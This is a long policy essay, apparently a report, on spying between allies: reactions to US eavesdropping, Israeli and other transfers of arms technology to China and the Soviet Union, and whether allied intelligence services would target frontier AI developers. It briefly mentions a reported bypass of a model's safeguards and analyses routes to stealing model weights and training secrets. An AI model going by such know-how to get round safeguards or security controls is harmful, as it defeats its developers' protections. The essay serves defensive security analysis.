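The French reaction to the documents WikiLeaks published in June 2015 lasted about a day. France summoned the American ambassador, President Hollande held an emergency meeting, and Obama telephoned him. According to DW's *Obama to end 'unacceptable' spying on allies* (2015), the French said that Obama had reaffirmed his commitment to ending such practices. This mostly repeated a promise not to spy on Hollande that the White House said Obama had made in 2013.

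In 2021, the news that Denmark had helped the NSA spy on its neighbours caused a similar stir. President Macron said this was "not acceptable between allies". Merkel agreed but was "reassured" by the Danish defence minister's remarks, according to DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal* (2021). Sweden's defence minister demanded to know about anything affecting Swedish companies as well as citizens. Three days after the story broke, Denmark's prime minister said she saw no need to restore relations with France or Germany.

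That September, Australia cancelled its order for French submarines in favour of a partnership with the United States and Britain. Le Drian (2021), in *France recalls ambassadors to US and Australia over submarines*, called this "unacceptable behaviour among allies", much the same phrase Macron had used about the eavesdropping. This time France recalled its ambassadors to both countries. According to the French foreign ministry, France had never before recalled its ambassador to the United States. The cancellation took a large, visible contract away from a French company, whereas nobody could say what the eavesdropping had cost.

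### The costs compared

| Who was caught | Public protest | Expulsion | Prosecution | Lost cooperation | Commercial penalty | Time to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1985–87 | Strong | None reported | Pollard jailed for life; Sella indicted | Some intelligence sharing; air force course | Perhaps higher aid | A month for the air base dispute; otherwise undated |
| France, 1993 | Mainly from companies | Two officials reportedly recalled | None reported | None reported | Hughes left the air show | Unclear |
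| United States, in France, 1995 | Ambassador summoned twice | Five asked to leave | None | Most CIA work in France | None reported | Over eight months, perhaps years |
| United States, in Germany, 2014 | Ambassador called in | Station chief | Markus R., eight years | None announced | None reported | Cooperation continued |
| United States, through the BND, 2015 | Airbus complaint | None | No charges announced | Internet data from Bad Aibling | None reported | Over eight months |
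| United States, in France, 2015 | Ambassador summoned | None | None reported | None | None reported | About a day |
| United States and Denmark, 2021 | Explanations demanded | None | Only over alleged leaks | None reported | None reported | Days |

The table mostly supports the view that the consequences of being caught are minor and short-lived. The spying also seems to have continued. Americans were accusing France of new operations about a year after its 1990 promise, the CIA still listed Israel as a serious offender in 1996, and the NSA's order on French contracts was in force in 2012, 17 years after the Paris affair.

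Victims rarely impose a heavier penalty, because they usually want something from the state they have caught. In June 2026, when NBC News reported the higher threat rating for Israel, officials said cooperation on Iran remained robust. Al Bawaba's *Report of "Critical" Israeli espionage threat raises tensions with Washington* (2026) adds that American officials visiting Israel now carry temporary phones and are more careful about where they discuss sensitive matters. Governments can continue such precautions indefinitely without starting a dispute.

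Exposure may still deter some spying. If a station chief drops an operation for fear of being caught, the decision leaves no trace. CIA sources thought the Paris affair might have discouraged spying elsewhere in Western Europe. The published NSA documents on allies end in the early 2010s, so they cannot show whether the scandals of 2013 to 2015 changed American behaviour.

### Costs that come later

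Inquiries, stricter laws and lost business can follow years later, and some see these as the real penalty, but they often don't affect the government that did the spying. The German laws of 2016 and 2021 regulate the BND, not the NSA. Denmark's commission concentrated on Danish citizens and on what the Danish service had told its overseers, according to the preparatory work quoted by the FE Commission (2021). Prosecutors then charged the service's former head and a former defence minister with revealing secrets but dropped the charges after a Supreme Court ruling in 2023, and nobody stood trial for helping to spy on Denmark's neighbours.

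American companies did lose some business. In June 2014 the German government decided not to renew Verizon's contract for government networks and turned to Deutsche Telekom. In 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, the EU's highest court struck down agreements that many companies had relied on to transfer personal data to the United States. But both setbacks arose mainly from the mass surveillance that Snowden revealed, and would probably have followed even if the NSA had never spied on a European arms maker.

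Germany also began to spend more on its own spying. Gotkowska reported in 2014 that the BND planned a technical programme costing 300 million euros by 2020, and she expected the double agent affair to make parliament more willing to fund such programmes. The programme was already under way, so the scandal at most helped it.

By 2026 at least one American ally was making plans in case Washington stopped sharing intelligence, according to a former American intelligence official cited in the Economist article published by Infobae. The article attributes this concern to President Trump's disdain for allies, his brief suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, his trade war and his talk of annexing friendly territory. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) also describes a trend towards greater autonomy among American partners.

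*Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) attributes Europe's rethinking of its defence to doubts about NATO's guarantee, the threat to annex Greenland and the suspension of aid to Ukraine, including, in October 2026, warnings of ballistic missiles. It does not list espionage among the reasons. A study by the research institute RAND, reported in *Hasty US exit from Europe could drive allies away from American arms* (Scanlon, 2026), links a turn away from American weapons to a rapid withdrawal of American troops, so espionage would not be the main cause there either.

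When Germany learned in 2015 that the NSA had misused a shared station, it cut the internet link but restored it within a year because it needed American intelligence. Allies have planned for independence more because they might lose that intelligence than because they discovered Americans were spying on them. Old scandals may still make it easier for Europeans to believe that Washington would act against them.

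## Whether technology taken by an ally reaches third countries

Governments forgive an ally's spying more easily if the ally keeps the stolen secrets to itself. The ally the GAO called Country A reportedly sold or traded some of the information it collected, but the GAO did not name any buyers.

Technology can pass through an ally to a third country in three ways. In the radar example, country B might buy a radar from its ally A, promise not to pass it on, and sell a copy to country C. B's intelligence service might steal the radar's drawings so that B's arms industry could sell C a radar based on them. Or one of B's officials might sell A's secrets even though B tries to guard them. Only the theft of the drawings involves B spying on A, and there is very little public evidence that allies resell what they steal.

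### Copying what an ally sold

Countries that buy American weapons must promise not to pass them, or technical data about them, to anyone else without permission. In *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers*, Clarke (1995) argued that Israel broke this promise far more often than any other ally. He relied heavily on interviews with unnamed American officials, who worried most about reverse engineering, in which Israeli engineers took an American weapon apart, copied the design with some changes and exported the result as their own.

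One of the oldest disputes was over the Python-3, an air-to-air missile that Clarke describes as an adaptation of the American Sidewinder. Israel sold it to China, which apparently sold its own version, the PL-8, to Iraq. Israel first said that the missile was essentially an Israeli design, and later that the export version had no American components. The later claim, even if true, did not settle the dispute, because a missile without American parts can still follow an American design.

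Physical evidence of such transfers is rare. Former American officials told Clarke that Israel and the Dutch company Delft had made unauthorised sales of American thermal-imaging tank sights to China. China put the sights on tanks and sold some of the tanks to Iraq, which used them against US Marines in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States then obtained proof of the transfer. But Clarke does not report whose sights were on those tanks, so they may have come through the Netherlands rather than Israel.

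The best-known case is the Lavi, a fighter that Israel developed with American money and cancelled in 1987. According to Lopez in Flight International, the US Office of Naval Intelligence concluded in the 1990s that China had acquired American technology through the Lavi and used it in its new fighter, the J-10. Israel and China denied it. The Federation of American Scientists' web page *J-10 (Jian-10 Fighter aircraft 10) / F-10* mentions help from Israeli engineers who had worked on the Lavi, and also a single American F-16 that Pakistan had supplied. If that is right, two partners of the United States contributed to the same aircraft.

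China probably had some Israeli help with the J-10. It is much harder to say how much American technology came with that help, because an engineer who moves from one fighter project to another brings his experience with him and may not know which parts of it are American.

### The audit of 1992

In spring 1992 a report by the State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, described a "systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers" by a major recipient of American arms, going back to about 1983. The public version did not name Israel, but the classified one did, according to JTA's *State Dept. Clears Israel on Patriots*.

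Funk was auditing the office that licensed arms exports, because companies had complained that it was slow, when he found that officials had ignored scores of intelligence reports about Israeli sales. His report is strong evidence that the warnings existed and that officials neglected them, but weaker evidence that the warnings were correct.

The officials he criticised made the same point. *Report of Audit*, a web page by an advocacy group that obtained a censored copy in 2011, quotes their reply, which mocked the idea that anything in an intelligence publication "must be true". *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a separate multi-agency review that found "almost all" of the reports not credible. According to Clarke, however, the CIA director confirmed in a 1990 letter that the intelligence was highly credible. The reports are still secret,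 so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Part of the disagreement was about what counted as a violation. A congressional source told JTA that the unauthorised sales seemed to involve items such as "screws, nuts and bolts". American officials said that any American part, or any technology derived from one, brought the whole weapon under the rules. By that interpretation, Israel could have committed many violations, many of them trivial.

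Funk's findings on enforcement are harder to dispute. The licensing office had checked how buyers were using the goods only three or four times, and never for a major weapon, despite thousands of commercial sales to Israel. Its staff could inspect a private Israeli buyer only if Israeli officials agreed.

### The Patriot allegation

Just before the audit came out, an American official disclosed intelligence that Israel might have given China technology from the Patriot, the American missile that had defended Israel against Iraqi Scuds a year earlier. China could have used it to make its own ballistic missiles harder to shoot down. Israel denied the charge and let an American team inspect its Patriots. On 2 April the State Department announced that it had found "no evidence" of a transfer, as quoted in The Washington Times' *Israel* (1992).

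The inspection was good evidence that no missile had left Israel, but many American officials dismissed it because it could not show whether someone had copied the manuals. In January 1993 Robert Gates, the departing director of the CIA, said that China did have Patriot technology but that officials disagreed about whether it came from Israel. Several other countries also had Patriots by then. According to an unnamed official, Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, concluded that Israel was responsible. Since that account is secondhand and the only published inquiry found nothing, the Patriot story should not count as a case of diversion.

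### Two sales without American technology

Evron (2013), in *Between Beijing and Washington*, counts more than sixty defence deals between Israel and China up to 2000, worth perhaps $1–2 billion altogether. The two that caused the worst rows with Washington apparently involved no American technology.

In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar system mounted on a Russian aircraft. The United States objected that the system would strengthen China in a conflict over Taiwan and could lead to American deaths. Israel replied that the Phalcon contained no protected American technology, and Evron writes that Washington never disputed this. Israel cancelled the deal anyway in July 2000. It faced implicit threats to its military aid and wanted American support in its talks with the Palestinians. Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation, according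 to The Forward's *US Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*.

The Harpy is a drone that finds enemy radars and destroys them by crashing into them. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor 2005) reports that Israel had sold China about a hundred by 1999, for $55–70 million. Israel had told Washington, which was unhappy but did not explicitly object. In 2004 China sent parts back to Israel. Israel called the work routine maintenance, but American officials believed it was an upgrade that might let the drones find a radar even after its crew had switched it off. Shichor thinks the Pentagon was also worried about a newer model, which drew on joint American–Israeli research. If so, its concern was partly about American technology.

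The American reaction was far tougher than any Israel had faced over espionage since the Pollard affair. The Pentagon cut weapons and technology transfers and limited Israel's part in the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35, according to The Washington Times (2005). The Pentagon also demanded the removal of senior Israeli defence officials, and the defence ministry's director general, Amos Yaron, resigned that August. The pressure worked much as it had in the dispute over Aviem Sella's air base.

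The two defence ministries signed a classified understanding in August 2005. A Pentagon spokesman said it gave the United States no veto over Israeli sales, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005). Israel's ambassador described its main principle as "mutual consultation" (United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005)). Evron nevertheless reports that exports of certain items to China need American approval, which can take so long that the deal falls through, so for those items consultation is close to a veto.

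Israel also changed its arms export rules. Until 2006 a single unit of the defence ministry both promoted exports and licensed them. A separate directorate then took over the licensing, and a 2007 law gave the foreign ministry a say in it. The new system was sometimes stricter than the American one. Israeli companies, for example, could not sell security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, although other Western companies did.

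### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Japanese and Norwegian companies had caused a similar scandal twenty years earlier, also by selling their own technology. From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controls.

Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and its rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine evaded the rules by telling the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. The authorities learned of the deal in 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom.

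American officials claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter and that regaining the lost advantage would cost billions of dollars. More precisely shaped propellers do make less noise. But Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Material from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow, had also revealed how easily the Americans could follow Soviet submarines, which gave the Soviets a reason to quieten them sooner. Norwegian police later found that companies in several other Western European countries had sold the Soviet Union machine tools with Kongsberg controls. The Toshiba machines probably helped, but nobody has shown how much.

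A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and excluded the two parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period.

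### Pollard's documents and Moscow

The most serious allegation about passing on stolen secrets is that Israel gave some of Jonathan Pollard's documents to the Soviet Union. Moscow would have valued them, since they included American intelligence on Soviet weapons. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in his 1991 book *The Samson Option* that Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir had passed edited material to the Soviets to improve relations. Shamir's office denied it.

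Hersh's main named source was Ari Ben-Menashe, who had worked for Israeli military intelligence. Congressional investigators looking into a different affair later found Ben-Menashe's testimony not credible. Hersh also cited a second Israeli, whom he did not name.

Another version is that Soviet agents inside Israel obtained the documents without the government's knowledge. This is plausible because Soviet intelligence did have agents in Israel in those years, but nobody has published evidence that any of them saw Pollard's material. The suspicion grew partly because the CIA was losing agents in the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, accounts for most of those losses. The claim that Pollard's documents reached Moscow is unproven and, on the published evidence, more likely wrong than right.

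### The arrest of August Hanning

On 6 October 2026 German police arrested August Hanning, who led the BND when it agreed to work with the NSA at Bad Aibling. ABC News' *Germany's former intelligence chief faces espionage allegations* (2026) reports that prosecutors suspect him of treasonous espionage and other offences. They allege that Manfred D., a senior BND employee, supplied him with about 2,000 documents for money between 2010 and 2022, and that Hanning used them in his private consulting business.

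Prosecutors say that Hanning passed information to an employee of a foreign service in one instance. In another, he allegedly used secret material to write an analysis for such an employee, but investigators do not know whether it arrived. They have not named the services. ntv's *Hanning hatte offenbar heiklen Kontakt nach China* (2026) relays reports of ties to a Chinese diplomat, but such contact does not show that Hanning gave the diplomat anything. In late November, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Hanning's complaint against his detention, according to *Bundesgerichtshof* (Knauth, 2026). His lawyer calls the detention disproportionate, given Hanning's age and health. No court has tried the accusations.

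The allegations concern state secrets, not industrial technology, and prosecutors have not said that any of the documents came from an ally. The case is relevant because the BND receives a great deal from its partners. The chair of the parliamentary committee overseeing the German services said Germany needed to reach out to allied agencies that might have lost trust in the BND. If prosecutors are right, the BND president's chief of staff sold documents for ten years, and any technical secrets from an ally held in that office would have been just as exposed.

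### What decides whether technology moves on

| What moved | Destination | How the seller or source had it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank sights | China, then Iraq | Apparently received lawfully | Physical evidence, described by unnamed former officials |
| Python-3 missile | China, perhaps Iraq | Allegedly copied from American missiles | Sale well established; American content disputed |
| Lavi technology | China | Developed with American help | An intelligence assessment, denied by both countries |
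| Patriot technology | China | Received lawfully | Unconfirmed |
| Phalcon radar | China (cancelled) | Israel's own | Acknowledged by both governments |
| Harpy drone | China | Israel's own | Acknowledged by both governments |
| Milling machines and controls | Soviet Union | The companies' own | Convictions in Japan |
| Pollard's documents | Soviet Union | Stolen | A discredited source and an unnamed one |
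| BND documents | Foreign services, not named | Taken by an insider | Prosecutors' accusation |

When an ally passed on someone else's technology, it had usually received it lawfully. But in the three best-documented cases, the sellers owned the technology, so a ban on espionage between allies would not have prevented those sales.

The count may understate the resale of stolen technology. An auditor can compare the licences and contracts from a lawful sale with what turns up elsewhere, but the owner of a stolen design may not know it was stolen.

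Commercial need explains much of the Israeli record. According to Evron, the Israeli defence industry earns more than 70 percent of its income from exports because the home market is too small to support it. Israel's leaders approved sales to China around 1979 partly because they had lost a major customer in the Iranian revolution. China wanted weapons that Western countries would not sell it. Once Russia began offering China advanced weapons cheaply in the 1990s, Israeli sales fell, well before the worst of the American pressure.

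Export controls work better when the people who grant licences are not also trying to win orders, as they were in Israel until 2006. The controls also depend on honest applications. Japan had rules against selling the milling machines, but nobody checked whether Toshiba Machine was telling the truth about the model.

A buyer's promise not to pass a weapon on is also hard to verify. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had records for only 44 percent of the most closely monitored items it had sent to Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza (Defense News, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, 2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. The gaps in the records don't show that any weapons are missing, but the Pentagon might be slow to notice if one reached a third country.

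How easily the recipient can make more also matters. The Soviet Union wanted Toshiba's machines because it could not readily build its own, and having a few did not enable it to make hundreds. A customer can copy software, like an AI model's weights, without a factory, and Evron reports that Israeli civilian companies have often shown Chinese customers their source code to win a deal. Know-how is almost as hard to recover as software. Washington could stop the Phalcon sale in 2000 because the aircraft was still in Israel, but by then China was making its own version of the Python.

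## Whether allied services would target frontier AI developers

No allied intelligence service is publicly known to have targeted a frontier AI developer. American prosecutors have not charged anyone with spying on such a developer for an ally. The first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, of a former Google engineer in January 2026, involved China. The closest thing to an exception is a criminal case in San Francisco about a hidden recorder, but nobody has shown that a government was behind it.

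### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company who is accused of placing it. Saudi Arabia is a close security partner of the United States, so if the Saudi state was behind the device, this would be a case of spying by an ally. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments. Tucker reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) that OpenAI had no indication that Alfozan had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

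Prosecutors have pointed to several links with the Saudi state. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, reports that a member of the royal family was allegedly recruiting Alfozan for a job on a planned AI initiative. The Saudi consulate also offered to help fund his release. Neither link proves much, because French diplomats tried to help Marc Goldberg after his arrest in California, and any government may invite its citizens home to work. A state that expects to hire an engineer will also soon have much of what he knows, so it has less reason to ask him to record meetings.

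The judge initially kept Alfozan in custody but granted him $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors still say his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

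So far the case looks a lot like that of Takashi Okamoto, the Japanese scientist who allegedly took samples from Cleveland to a job at a state-funded institute. A jury could convict Alfozan without establishing whom the recordings were for, because the charge does not require a foreign government to be involved.

IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a broader accusation from the New York Times, which found, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that AI companies face spying from Russia and "Persian Gulf states" as well as from China. Several Gulf states are American partners. But IANS's summary does not connect any Gulf intelligence service to an incident, so this is an anonymous press claim.

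The lack of a known case of an allied service targeting a frontier AI developer is weak evidence that none has occurred. France reportedly recruited its informants at IBM in 1987, and the Americans found out in late 1989. An allied service that recruited someone at an AI company in 2025 could easily still be undetected.

An ally's spying is also more likely to go unnoticed because the United States has fewer investigators, and they are mostly watching China. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused China-based companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as Townsend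 reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The administration has also disbanded a joint strike force against technology theft, according to six people who spoke to the New York Times.

### Four kinds of secret

An ally could want several different things from a frontier AI developer and, judging by past cases, some are much more likely targets than others.

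| What the ally would learn | Who could use it | Closest past case | How likely a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough computing power | The boxes Israeli officers carried out of a camera factory | Unlikely while access lasts |
| Training methods | A rival developer | French recruits at IBM | Possible |
| Coming capabilities and release dates | Ministries, cyber defence agencies, rival developers | The NSA's order on French contract proposals | Likely |
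| What Washington will do about AI | Ministries | The CIA's lunches with Henri Plagnol | Very likely |

The last column is a judgement based on the better-documented operations, in which services mostly collected information that a few officials could use immediately, without needing a factory. The CIA wanted France's negotiating position, Pollard's handlers wanted reports on Arab and Soviet weapons, and the NSA wanted to know what finance ministers thought of the euro crisis.

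Information about Washington's plans fits this pattern best. A government that relies on American models wants to know whether the United States will restrict them, on what terms, and whether it will make exceptions. Government departments hold most of this information, but a developer negotiating with officials has some too.

Early news of a model's abilities is useful for similar reasons. In June 2026 the Five Eyes warned jointly that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A country outside the alliance would want to know more precisely when. French and German intelligence had a similar problem in 2022, when they distrusted American and British warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine but had no means of checking them, according to the Economist article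 published by Infobae. A source inside a developer would let an ally check what Washington tells it about AI.

Training methods include the choice of data, the settings for a large training run and, perhaps most usefully, a list of the experiments that failed. A competing developer could save a great deal of computing power by not repeating those experiments. These methods are the closest equivalent to what Bull allegedly wanted from IBM and, as in that case, the recipient needs good engineers and expensive equipment to use them. Spying is also less necessary for obtaining methods, because companies can hire people who know them.

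Model weights would be the most complete thing to steal, because a thief could use them without understanding how the developer made them. But stealing them would take a large operation against the company's most closely guarded asset, when access to the model is normally for sale.

The conference room at OpenAI was apparently used to discuss three of the four subjects in the table: technical progress, product plans and talks with the government. A listener there could hear about all three without access to the model weights.

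### The order of 12 June 2026

Two of the best American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were unavailable to all customers for two weeks in June 2026, and one of them stayed off sale until July. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. The models are closely related, but Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026).

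In a letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

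A rule based on nationality is hard to apply to a cloud service that has never required customers to prove theirs. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of at chips and other hardware.

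Anthropic's description of the order does not suggest any exception for allies. Britain had more reason than most allies to expect one, because it belongs to the Five Eyes and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The wording still covered the British officials who had helped with the tests.

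*US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that leaders in Europe and in Canada, a Five Eyes member, were alarmed that arbitrary American rules could cut off their countries' projects. Changing supplier would not have fully solved the problem, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

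On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic brought the models back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an export licence was no longer needed. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

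The standoff ended quickly, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". A second order could hurt allies more than the first did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advice, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggests that companies consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. The June shutdown also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to end it.

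A source in the Commerce Department might have given an ally more warning of the order than a spy inside Anthropic. The company announced the shutdown on the evening the letter arrived, so unless it already knew that an order was coming, a spy there could have given only a few hours' warning. During the negotiations that followed, a source on either side could have reported what Washington wanted and when access was likely to return.

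### Why an ally might steal

The argument that allies would go further and try to take methods or weights starts with their dependence on American companies, a handful of which make most of the leading Western models. If a government builds its tax administration or cyber defences around one of these models, it gives Washington some control over whether those services work. Israel's response to the arms embargoes suggests that this kind of dependence can lead a state to steal an ally's technology.

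Buying access could also expose an intelligence service's interests and operations to the developer. Customers send their questions to the developer's computers, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. An allied service that asked about a Russian network would reveal its interest in that network to an American company. If the service used the model to help break into the network, Anthropic might notice, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the American government. The service could avoid this exposure by running a copy of the weights on its own computers.

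Allied services may also consider the technology valuable enough to justify the risk of spying. American officials already describe leading AI models as a matter of national security, and allies can reach the same conclusion. Intelligence services have historically taken larger risks for weapons than for consumer goods. An ally that thinks advanced AI will decide future wars would not want to depend permanently on another country's permission to use it.

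Allies also have easy opportunities to recruit staff. France seems to have recruited mostly its own citizens at IBM, and the AI companies employ engineers from all over the world. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff. The warning the article quotes about fake applicants mentions no country, and the risk of pressure does not depend on whether the state is friendly.

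If the United States adopted David Cohen's proposal to steal secrets for American firms, it would have a weaker case for objecting when an ally stole secrets from OpenAI to help its own firms. Cohen sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

### Cheaper ways to get a model

The opposite argument is that an ally has several lawful ways to get most of what it wants. Since 1 July, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, an allied ministry has been able to buy access much as a company does. Stealing the model would save the ministry the subscription fees, but it would then have to pay for the chips, electricity and engineers to run it, and few governments would start a dispute with Washington over the difference in cost.

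A government that mainly wants to know what models can do can ask to test them. Britain's institute tested Fable 5 before its launch, legally and with the developer's help, and presumably learned a good deal about the model's abilities. France and Japan have set up their own institutes. Testing gives an ally much of the early warning it might otherwise seek from a spy. However, the developer decides how much the testers see, and they learn little about how a model was made.

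Governments can also fund developers at home. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. American officials told Axios that Japanese models, like Chinese ones, had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected, at much lower cost. A country whose companies are catching up lawfully has less to gain from theft and more to lose, because American customers or regulators might then suspect that its companies' progress was stolen.

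Open-weight models are the cheapest way for an ally to obtain advanced AI. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and keep it whatever the US government does. An intelligence service can also run it privately, without an American company seeing its questions. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some may already contain a little American know-how. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, described Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it considered attempts at distillation. All three have published model weights. If Anthropic is right, an ally could get some of the benefit of that copying by lawfully downloading the models, though it might hesitate to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work.

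Stolen weights also lose value quickly. Anthropic showed a preview of Mythos to a small group of partners in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. A service that had spent a year preparing to steal the preview would have had the second-best version within two months, without updates or technical support. An older model can still be useful, particularly for work too sensitive to send to an American company. But to keep its country at the frontier, the service would have to keep stealing newer models, risking discovery each time.

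An ally caught stealing from a frontier AI developer might face worse consequences than in most past affairs, because the developer could stop serving that state, which is an obvious and proportionate penalty. The June order showed that a developer can do this in an evening. Fear that the ally would let the stolen technology reach other countries would add to the pressure, since allies have allegedly let American arms technology reach China before.

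On balance, the case against stealing weights is stronger than the case for it, but only while allies have reliable access to the models. The case against stealing other kinds of secrets is much weaker, because a subscription doesn't provide information such as the Commerce Department's plans for next month.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Companies that want to protect their model weights usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The report divides attackers into five numbered categories by the resources they can draw on. It then describes five security levels, each meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number and in those below it.

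| Category | Typical attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Security level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
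| 5 | The most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The top two categories differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. A very good service belongs in category 4 when a developer is one of its hundreds of targets, and in category 5 when its government decides that the weights matter more than almost anything else. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

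These definitions do not depend on nationality, so they cover allies without naming them. A French or Israeli operation belongs in the same category as a Russian one of the same size and skill. But the amount an ally would need to spend may be a poor guide to the danger it poses, because friendly governments test models, send delegations and host data centres, and their citizens work for the developers. Judging the threat by budgets alone would repeat a mistake that American arms makers made with liaison officers.

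Later schemes have built on RAND's levels more than they have replaced them:

- In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended particular RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities.
- Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 aimed to stop most attackers but excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to state which attackers they are defending against. They must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect.
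- California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties".

None of these singles out allied services. Under the European code, a developer could decide that it expects the DGSE to be interested, or it could leave the DGSE out. Anthropic's 2025 exclusion covered both friendly and hostile states.

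American government policy is less neutral. According to IANS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff. A White House official described the government's various measures as protection against "foreign adversaries". If agencies brief companies only about adversaries, the companies' security staff may not think to ask about allies.

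All these schemes have a more basic limitation as a defence against friendly states: they concentrate on weights, which are the least likely of the four kinds of secret for an ally to steal at present. A company that reached SL5 could still leak other secrets, such as its release dates, in conversation over dinner.

Some developers guard more than their model weights. OpenAI has put public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and it has recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin. Anthropic has hired former American intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. These recruits' experience should also help against allied services, if they are willing to suspect people from countries they used to work with.

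### Five countries compared

The arguments apply to some allies much more than to others. One way to see this is to score countries on five conditions drawn from the earlier cases:

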